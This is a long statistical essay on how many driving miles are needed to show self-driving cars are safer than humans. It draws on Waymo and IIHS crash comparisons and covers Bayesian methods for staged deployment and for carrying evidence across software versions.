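American drivers in 2013 had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. These events are far more common than deaths, so supporting the same claims about them takes far fewer miles. The table compares these rates with the death rates for 2013 and 2025. The 2025 rate comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

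| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths, 2013 (1.09) | Deaths, 2025 (1.10) | Injuries, 2013 (77) | Crashes, 2013 (190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 272 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measured to within 20%, at the human rate | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Lower than the human rate, if really 20% lower (50% power) | 5.0 billion | 4.9 billion | 70 million | 28 million |
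| The same, with 80% power | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The imaginary fleet could drive the miles in the first row in two months for injuries and one month for crashes. The last row would take it about seven years for injuries and three for crashes. More recent rates barely change these columns. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 74 injuries per 100 million miles, which raises the 125 million miles for injuries to 130 million.

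The death rates for 2013 and 2025 are close mostly by coincidence. According to NHTSA, the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling to a projected 1.10 in 2025. A developer who drove 217 million miles without a death could have claimed 95% confidence that its death rate was below the 2021 rate, but only 91% confidence that it was below the 2025 rate. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, but the first-half rate is usually lower than the full-year rate. In 2025, the first-half rate was 1.05 and the full-year rate was 1.10.

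The required mileage depends more on location than on the year. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a zero-death test would need 637 million miles in Rhode Island but 188 million in New Mexico. A developer who tests in Rhode Island but uses the national rate has an easier benchmark, because the national rate is higher than the local one.

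The human rates for injuries and crashes are uncertain because people do not report all of them. Kalra and Paddock give estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles for the true rates in 2013. If a developer records every scrape and the human figures include only reported crashes, the comparison makes the car look worse than it is. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human rate would require even more miles.

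### Why a safer car takes longer to measure

Measuring a failure rate to a given relative precision takes a fixed number of failures, so a safer car has to drive further. Measuring the injury rate to within 20% takes about 125 million miles for a car that matches the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and about 620 million miles for a car whose rate is 80% lower, at 15.4.

Showing that the same car is safer than human drivers takes relatively little driving. An exact test that allows two injuries takes about 8.2 million miles, and the car has an 87% chance of passing. The test can be this short because the human injury rate is fixed, so the car's margin over it grows as the car gets safer.

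It is harder to tell whether a software update has made the car safer, because both injury rates are then unknown and both are low. Suppose an update lowers this car's injury rate by another 20%. To detect this with 95% confidence and 80% power, developers would have to drive each version about 1.8 billion miles, and few would leave their software unchanged for that long.

### Would it be enough to count crashes?

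If deaths are too rare to count, testers could count crashes instead, as Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list to the RAND report. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that 95% confidence would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

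His figure lies between the two that follow from Kalra and Paddock's rates: 1.6 million miles if human drivers have 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and 0.8 million if they have 382. Like the figure for deaths, it assumes that the car has no crashes, but Google's test cars had had 11 in about 1.3 million miles by 2015. A realistic road test for crashes would therefore be longer, but a large company could still drive tens of millions of miles.

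The harder question is whether crashes predict deaths. Critics of the RAND calculation think they do, since a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably also good at avoiding fatal ones. For human drivers the relationship is fairly stable but not constant. According to figures in *Quick Facts 2024*, police-reported crashes in the United States rose by 4% between 2022 and 2024 while deaths fell by 8%, so deaths per thousand crashes fell by 12%, from 7.2 to 6.4. A 12% error in predicting deaths from crashes would hardly matter if the car were several times safer than human drivers.

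But this ratio comes from human drivers, who brake late, swerve, or hit the car in front at low speed. A self-driving car may almost never do these things but, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian and not brake at all. Seat belts and airbags don't protect the pedestrian. Suppose such a car has half as many crashes as human drivers, but each crash is three times as likely to kill. Its death rate is then 50% higher. After 51 million miles, it would have had about 48 crashes, compared with 97 for human drivers, and there is a 43% chance that nobody would have died. A tester who looked only at crashes would conclude that the car was much safer.

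Nobody has shown that real self-driving cars behave like this, and a car with very few crashes of any kind seems unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do. Serious injuries and high-speed impacts also provide a partial check on the assumed number of deaths per crash, because they are more common than deaths and would reveal an unusually dangerous kind of crash sooner. Counting crashes is therefore a sensible way to get early evidence. But a claim about deaths that rests on crashes is only as reliable as the assumed number of deaths per crash, which the statistical confidence in the crash rate does not cover.

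### Is the failure rate the wrong thing to estimate?

Some critics go further and argue that RAND's whole approach is mistaken because it treats a car's safety as a single constant rate and compares it with a crude human average. Their points are mostly correct, but not all of them would reduce the miles needed.

Kalra and Paddock count deaths, but deaths in the same crash are not independent events. It would be better to count fatal crashes. In 2024 there were 36,297 fatal crashes and 39,254 deaths, so counting crashes lowers the human rate per 100 million miles from 1.19 to 1.10 and lengthens the zero-failure test from 252 million miles to 272 million. The difference is larger for injuries, since about 1.4 people are injured in each injury crash.

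A second correction reduces the mileage instead. A test fleet will count every crash that any of its cars is in, so the human figure should count every vehicle in a crash, which means that a collision between two cars counts twice. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists NHTSA's estimate of 55,620 vehicles involved in fatal crashes in 2024, or about 1.69 per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, the test takes 177 million miles, which is about a third less than the original 275 million but still far too many to drive before a car goes on sale.

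The critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark, because that average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the regulator wants a car to match sober drivers, the benchmark fatality rate has to be lower, which makes the test longer. Removing 41% of the deaths and leaving the miles unchanged would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 466 million. This is a crude upper estimate, because some of those crashes would have happened without alcohol and drunk drivers' miles should be removed too.

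The strongest objection is that the rate is not constant. When one car crashes, the developer can find the fault and repair it in every car at once, so the old record may make the current software look worse than it is. But a developer who knows that the rate has fallen still does not know what it is now. Butler and Finelli examined methods that use the failures before each repair to extrapolate the reliability after the last one. In one of the six programs they used, 98% of inputs caused a failure after the first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. The easily found faults were repaired first, and the remaining ones took longer and longer to appear. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, finding the last fault that kept these programs from meeting the aircraft requirement would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

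A car does not have to be nearly that reliable, so those times do not apply to road testing, but the underlying problem does. A fault that kills someone once in 100 million miles takes that many miles, on average, to appear, and the developer cannot repair it before finding it. The repair may also introduce a new fault that is just as rare. Continuous repair is a good reason to expect a car to become safer, but the developer still needs other evidence to show that it is safe enough.

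## What do the miles driven by real fleets show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The total was 170.7 million in December 2025, according to Waymo data cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). It passed 200 million in February 2026, and Waymo's figures for each city add up to 220.6 million by the end of March. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter.

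The miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They are enough to compare injuries and airbag deployments with those of human drivers, but not yet to compare deaths.

### Crashes and injuries

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule on crashes involving automated driving. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both sets of data include crashes that someone else caused.

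| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

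With 183 crashes, the injury rate has a sampling error of about ±15%, which meets a relative error target of ±20% but not ±10%. Three serious crashes are far too few to measure a rate, because the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes, a factor of 14. But even 8.8 is far below the human benchmark of 58, so the record supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, although the actual rate remains very uncertain.

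The count of three may also be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police reported a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained the police report in time. Only one of the three crashes was in Phoenix, but the area had a motorcyclist's death in September 2025 and a crash in June 2026 that Waymo reported to NHTSA as causing serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Either a police report is still missing or the police judged the June injuries to be less severe. If the true number were six, the reduction would still be 90%, and the lower end of the interval would be 77%.

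The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 241. They had nine head-on airbag crashes, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

The company calculated these figures itself, though its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

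The main independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Minor crashes are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often report nothing. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of every driverless-technology crash in the federal data for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police.

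According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Sampling error alone gives an interval of 59% to 75% for the reduction. The reduction also depends on the coders' judgement, and would have been 52% if they had counted 50% more crashes.

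IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more between cities: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS analysts chose which crashes to count and which benchmark to use, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 80%.

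Some critics look at citywide figures instead. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025, while deaths went from 26 to 27. But city totals are weak evidence about Waymo's safety because its fleet is so small. In the IIHS study, its cars drove about 50 million miles while human drivers in the same areas drove 222 billion, or roughly 4,400 miles for each of Waymo's. Waymo's share has grown since, but a city's total also depends on everyone else's driving and on whether robotaxi trips replace human driving or add to it. The San Francisco figures are a reason to doubt that robotaxis have already made cities safer, but robotaxis could still have a lower crash rate than human drivers.

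### Why the record does not yet settle deaths

At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles and 2.96 in the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June. A fleet with no deaths can show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate once it has driven far enough that human drivers would be expected to cause 3.0 deaths. That distance is about 275 million miles, and at the end of June Waymo was less than a week's driving short of it.

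But Waymo's cars cannot pass that test, because they have already been in at least two fatal crashes. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area reported it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second killed a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's account, relayed by Particle News, an empty Waymo had stopped for pedestrians while turning right when the motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another car then struck the rider and drove off. The federal crash record in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* also lists the Waymo as turning right without a driver.

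At the national rate of about 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 4.6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about 16% of the time, well above the 5% allowed for a claim at 95% confidence. If there was a third crash, the chance of three or fewer is 33%. With two crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

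Two fatal crashes would not be surprising for a much safer fleet either. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human one, the probability of two or more fatal crashes would still be about 23%. If deaths had fallen by 95%, as serious injuries did, the probability would be only about 2%. This is weak evidence because the national benchmark includes freeways and country roads, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths fell by 95% too.

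Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths. It reports deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. If its cars are in no fatal crashes beyond the first two, their fatal crash rate would be below the national rate at 95% confidence after about 373 million miles, which the fleet could reach around the end of 2026. The true confidence would be lower than 95% if an analyst chose that stopping point after seeing those two crashes.

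A unit error can make a small mileage total look conclusive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles after Waymo drove 7.14 million miles without a death. That bound would have shown that Waymo was safer than human drivers, but the rule of three gives 0.42 deaths per *million* miles, or 42 per 100 million.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but a sample of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

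### Does it matter who caused the crash?

Most of Waymo's recent serious crashes seem to be other drivers' fault. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the last four.

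Police findings are consistent with this. Reporters in Arizona collected 71 police reports on Waymo crashes, and officers had blamed the Waymo in 13% of them, according to Boing Boing (2025).

A comparison that counts only the crashes the robotaxi caused must also count only the crashes human drivers caused. If human drivers are to blame for half of the fatal crashes they are in, they would have caused about 2.3 over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have caused none about 10% of the time, so even if neither of the fatal crashes involving Waymo was its fault, the claim about deaths would still fall short of 95% confidence.

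Crash counts based on legal fault can also miss dangerous behaviour. A car that brakes for no reason may cause a rear-end crash for which the police blame the driver behind. Counts of all crashes include these cases, and the results are reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

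Counting only crashes in which the Waymo was hit misses those it was involved in without contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes without contact because the police data for human drivers leave them out too. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so including them would barely change the totals.

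Insurance claims are another way to measure responsibility. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which Jang summarises, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million miles. These claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers. At the human rate, 25 injury claims would have been expected, so the confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims is about 71% to 99%.

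### How much depends on the human benchmark

Human crash rates vary so much between places that an easier route can look like better driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A person who drove equally well in both cities and crashed at the average rate in each would appear 71% safer after moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Waymo therefore advises against using a national average and weights its benchmark by district.

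Waymo's adjustment leaves out some important conditions. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its current cities get little snow, so its record does not support any claim about driving in snow. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car's risk separately for fast and slow driving, at intersections and between them, and finds that safety can vary considerably within a single operational design domain.

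The human crash counts also need correcting. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

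Another part of Waymo's advantage comes from driving newer cars. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones. The newest human-driven vehicles therefore had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall.

Human drivers' rates also change over time. File names in Waymo (2025)'s release notes suggest a benchmark from 2022, while Waymo (2026) describes a comparison with human driving from the same period as its own. An old benchmark would overstate the current human rate if human driving had improved since, and the national road death rate fell by about 20% between 2021 and 2025.

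Three changes to the benchmark would all count against Waymo: removing the correction for unreported crashes, lowering the benchmark by 20% for newer cars, and lowering it by another 20% for better human driving. Together they would reduce the expected number of injury crashes to about 446, and Waymo's 183 would still be 59% fewer. The original benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for the difference to disappear.

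Robotaxis also have nobody in the driver's seat to be hurt, and they often travel empty, which lowers the number of injuries without preventing any crashes. Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, so the 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag suggests that empty seats explain little of the drop in injuries.

### One driver program, many versions

Jang treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk, so Waymo's cars had a different risk in mid-2023 than in mid-2024. Waymo still pools the miles from all its releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes for each release.

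Waymo's figures suggest that its crash rate has not been constant. In its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo counted 34 airbag crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200.2 million miles added only 46, or 0.23 per million. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of 34 or more of the 80 crashes falling in the first 71.1 million miles would be about one in a thousand. Better software, a different mix of streets or a change in how Waymo classifies crashes could explain the drop. The average over all software versions is therefore probably higher than the current cars' rate, though it would be too low after an update that made the cars less safe.

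The fleet provides less evidence about a new version than its total mileage suggests. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a version that runs on every car for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. At the average rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 60 for human drivers, which is enough to show that it is safer than they are. But if an update made the cars 50% more dangerous, they would have about 16 injury crashes, and a test at 95% confidence would detect the change less than half the time. Deaths would provide almost no evidence, because even human drivers would be expected to have only 0.27 fatal crashes over that distance. Developers therefore need a way to carry evidence over from older versions, which the next section discusses.

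The cars in a fleet all run the same program, so they can also share a fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, according to Humanoid Liability. A Ukrainian news article, bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, reports about 20 such incidents in Austin. If these incidents had the same cause, they should not count as 20 independent failures.

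If Waymo's 183 injury crashes came in groups of four with a shared cause, they would provide only about as much information as 46 independent crashes, and the sampling error would double from ±15% to ±29%. The comparison with human drivers would still hold, but shared causes matter more for rare situations that affect a whole city at once, such as blackouts. Suppose the fleet has been through 12 blackouts without a serious failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure in the next one is 22%, no matter how many miles the cars drove during those 12, and such a failure could involve many cars at once.

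### Miles with a human supervisor

A supervised car has a person on board who can take over when the software makes a mistake, so its crash record reflects the performance of both. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged police-reportable, 25 happened under supervision. Neither IIHS nor Waymo includes such crashes when calculating driverless crash rates.

The distinction matters most for Tesla, because drivers who use the supervised version of its Full Self-Driving must be ready to intervene. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles. If a supervised system would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, but the driver prevented 99% of those crashes, the car would crash once every 5 million miles. A company could then truthfully report one-twentieth the crash rate of human drivers, although the software alone would crash at five times the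 human rate.

Such a rate depends heavily on the driver's attention. If drivers prevented 98% of potential crashes instead of 99%, the number of crashes would double without any change to the software. IIHS warns that monotonous supervision can tire drivers and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The Standing General Order requires companies to report a crash if the automation was engaged within the last 30 seconds, so a crash is still reported when the driver takes over too late to prevent it. But to learn how safe the software would be alone, an analyst would also need a record of every intervention and an estimate of which ones prevented a crash.

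Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it on mostly on easy roads and drive the difficult ones themselves, the comparison with all human driving favours the software even if no one intervenes.

Understanding AI reports that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had two injury crashes in July 2025 and that Tesla has reported none since August, but redacts almost all the important details. Waymo's benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would need about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below this benchmark. If the count starts in July, the two crashes raise the requirement to about 1.9 million miles. Starting in August because the record looks better from then on would invalidate the stated confidence. If employees were on board to intervene, the result would again describe the software and the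 supervisor together.

Federal rules do not require companies to report mileage, and IIHS found that Waymo was the only robotaxi company to publish its driverless miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) objects that crash counts without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, depend on both a system's behaviour and the size of its fleet. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without the mileage these counts cannot show which company had the safer cars.

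## Can earlier evidence reduce the testing needed?

Before a car's road test begins, its developers have usually run it in simulation, checked its emergency-stop system, and perhaps driven an earlier version for millions of miles. The classical calculation leaves out this evidence and requires the same 275 million death-free miles for every car. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use the evidence to choose a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results to get a *posterior*.

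A prior is a complete distribution, and nobody has evidence for all of it, so assessors often pick a convenient formula. Zhao and colleagues warn that the formula adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify. These assumptions do little harm when testing produces enough failures to outweigh them, but they can determine the result when it produces none.

### Stating only what the evidence supports

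In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value", instead of a full prior. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest posterior confidence and reports that confidence. It grew out of work on expert judgement about software, including *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used a new variant of it for self-driving cars.

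In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the limit H is the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developer aims for a car a hundred times safer, with a rate of g = H/100. Before the road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car has reached this goal and is practically free of fatal faults. The assessor makes no claim about the other 10%.

In the worst case, that 10% lies just above H and the 90% lies at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. A car barely over the limit is the hardest to tell from a good one, whereas a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test. If the whole 10% lay at ten times the limit, about 7 million clean miles would be enough for 95% confidence.

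Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The prior odds that the car is good are 0.9/0.1 = 9. A car with death rate λ completes n miles without a death with probability e^(−λn), so a clean record multiplies the odds by

e^(−gn) / e^(−Hn) = e^((H−g)n).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Hence

9 · e^((H−g)n) = 19

n = ln(19/9) / (H − g) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

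For 99% confidence, the odds have to reach 99, which takes ln(11)/(H − g), or about 220 million miles. The next table gives the results for other priors.

| Prior confidence that the car has reached the goal | Death-free miles for 95% | Death-free miles for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 80% | 144 million | 297 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
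| 95% | none | 153 million |
| Classical calculation, no prior | 275 million | 422 million |

An assessor who gives the car an even chance of having a failure rate of g or lower needs about as many test miles as the classical calculation requires, and a more sceptical assessor needs more. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below g, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates for the test to strengthen.

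### What one death does to the claim

If the car kills someone just as it completes the 69 million miles, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to less than two in a million. The probability of exactly one death in n miles is close to λn·e^(−λn), which is tiny if λ is tiny. The assessor's 90% prior probability covers every rate from g down to the lowest rate the assessor thinks physically possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst on a perfectly driven car. After a death, the worst-case prior has the 90% at the floor instead of at g, because a death is almost impossible there.

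With no further deaths, the car would need about 1.56 billion miles in total to return to 95% confidence. After two deaths, it would need about 3.0 billion. Waymo has been in two fatal crashes and has driven 271 million miles. The classical requirement rises much less, only about doubling after two deaths.

The large increase in required testing after a death is partly reasonable, because a death is strong evidence against the belief that justified the short test. But the size of the increase depends on the floor, a number that hardly anyone could check. With a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the total after one death would be about 920 million miles. The method therefore saves a great deal of testing if the car never fails, but a failure can make the required testing much longer.

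### Extending deployment in stages

Even 69 million miles is a lot of test driving to do before a car goes on sale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem as circular, because only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify.

One option is to claim safety for only a short period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this argument to airliners. A new type may make about 1,000 test flights, far too few to predict the safety of the tens of millions that follow. But at certification the assessor only needs confidence in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for the next six.

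Early operation is valuable because a small doubt about a system's safety can account for nearly all of the risk. Strigini (2025) considers a case in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the dangerous 10%. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk on the next one is at most about 4 in 100,000, however dangerous the 10% are. The worst prior here differs from the one for road miles because an aircraft far over a safety limit adds more to the risk than one just over it. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives overly optimistic results.

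Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned the staged approach into a rule for fleets. Suppose the assessor is 92% confident that a vehicle has no fault that could cause an accident, and has no opinion about its accident probability per trip, q, if it does have one. After N trips without an accident, the probability that the next kN trips will also be free of accidents is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

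[0.92 + 0.08(1 − q)^(N+kN)] / [0.92 + 0.08(1 − q)^N].

If q were large, the vehicle would already have had an accident, and if it were very small, the vehicle would probably get through the next kN trips too. The worst value of q lies in between. For k = 5, it is about one accident in 2.7N trips, which makes the expression just over 95%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet will complete five times as many further trips without an accident as it already has. Bishop and colleagues call this the *confidence horizon*.

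A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident has a horizon of ten months. The horizon is shorter if the fleet is growing. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its current value when the fleet is √6 ≈ 2.45 times its current age, and the horizon is only 1.45 times that age. In one example, five industrial vehicles have run for two years, which gives a horizon of ten years. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

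The prior still limits what the assessor can claim. To be 95% confident that the fleet will complete as much operation again without a failure, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82%. For a hundred times as much operation, the required prior confidence is almost 95%, so the past driving adds practically nothing.

Nobody can seriously claim that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues apply the rule to such cars only as an approximation for early tests. If the decision maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, the approximation holds for about the first million kilometres, which Waymo's fleet now covers in roughly a day. The rule also can't be used after the vehicle causes an accident, because the accident disproves the belief that the vehicle has no faults.

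Deploying a fleet in stages doesn't make a faulty vehicle safer. If 8% of such vehicles have a dangerous fault, there is up to an 8% chance that the fleet will eventually have an accident, whatever the schedule. A slow start means fewer vehicles are on the road when the fault appears, but the people around them still bear the risk. The evidence gathered before deployment therefore has to justify the first trips on its own.

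### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A developer who updates the software would like to count the old version's miles as evidence for the new one. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor must also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If they are certain, the miles of both versions are added together. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the earlier assumptions. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles with it. An assessor who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch.

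This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version had reached the goal. About the new version, they have said only that they are 80% confident it is no worse than the old one.

Once the old version has a long enough record without failures, further failure-free miles with it *lower* the guaranteed confidence in the new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Being "80% confident that the new version is no worse" leaves open the circumstances in which it is worse. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 20% on the case in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit. Each failure-free mile makes it more likely that the old version is almost perfect,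 and so raises the probability of that case.

The effect disappears if the assessor can justify the stronger belief that the new version is probably no worse *however safe the old one is*. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. Their example is an independent safety monitor added to an otherwise unchanged system. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would also fail, unless the designers made a mistake.

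Under this assumption, a very long clean record for the old version leads to the same formula as in the worked case, with confidence in the improvement replacing the 90% prior. An assessor who is 80% confident in the improvement needs 144 million miles with the new version, one who is 90% confident needs 69 million, and one who is at least 95% confident needs none. The old miles can raise the starting confidence in the new version only up to the assessor's confidence in the improvement.

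Unconditional improvement is much harder to argue for when a developer retrains a neural network, because the new network can fail where the old one succeeded. The results also assume that the old version had no failures, so they do not apply directly to a fleet such as Waymo's.

The same reasoning applies when driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with unchanged software. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace about 120 summer ones. This is a modest saving for a fairly mild change, and the method does not yet cover a change of conditions that also includes a software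 update.

### When the log does not record the type of failure

All these calculations treat a failure as a single kind of event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that this can make a cautious method too optimistic. They model a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly, with probability P, or by missing a real danger, with probability Q, so its failure probability per decision is P + Q. A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed log also records which kind of failure occurred.

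The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, both logs lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the monitor makes enough correct decisions to give 95% confidence in some ceiling, then makes one mistake. The number of further correct decisions needed to return to 95% depends on the log and on what the assessor believes about the smallest possible failure probabilities.

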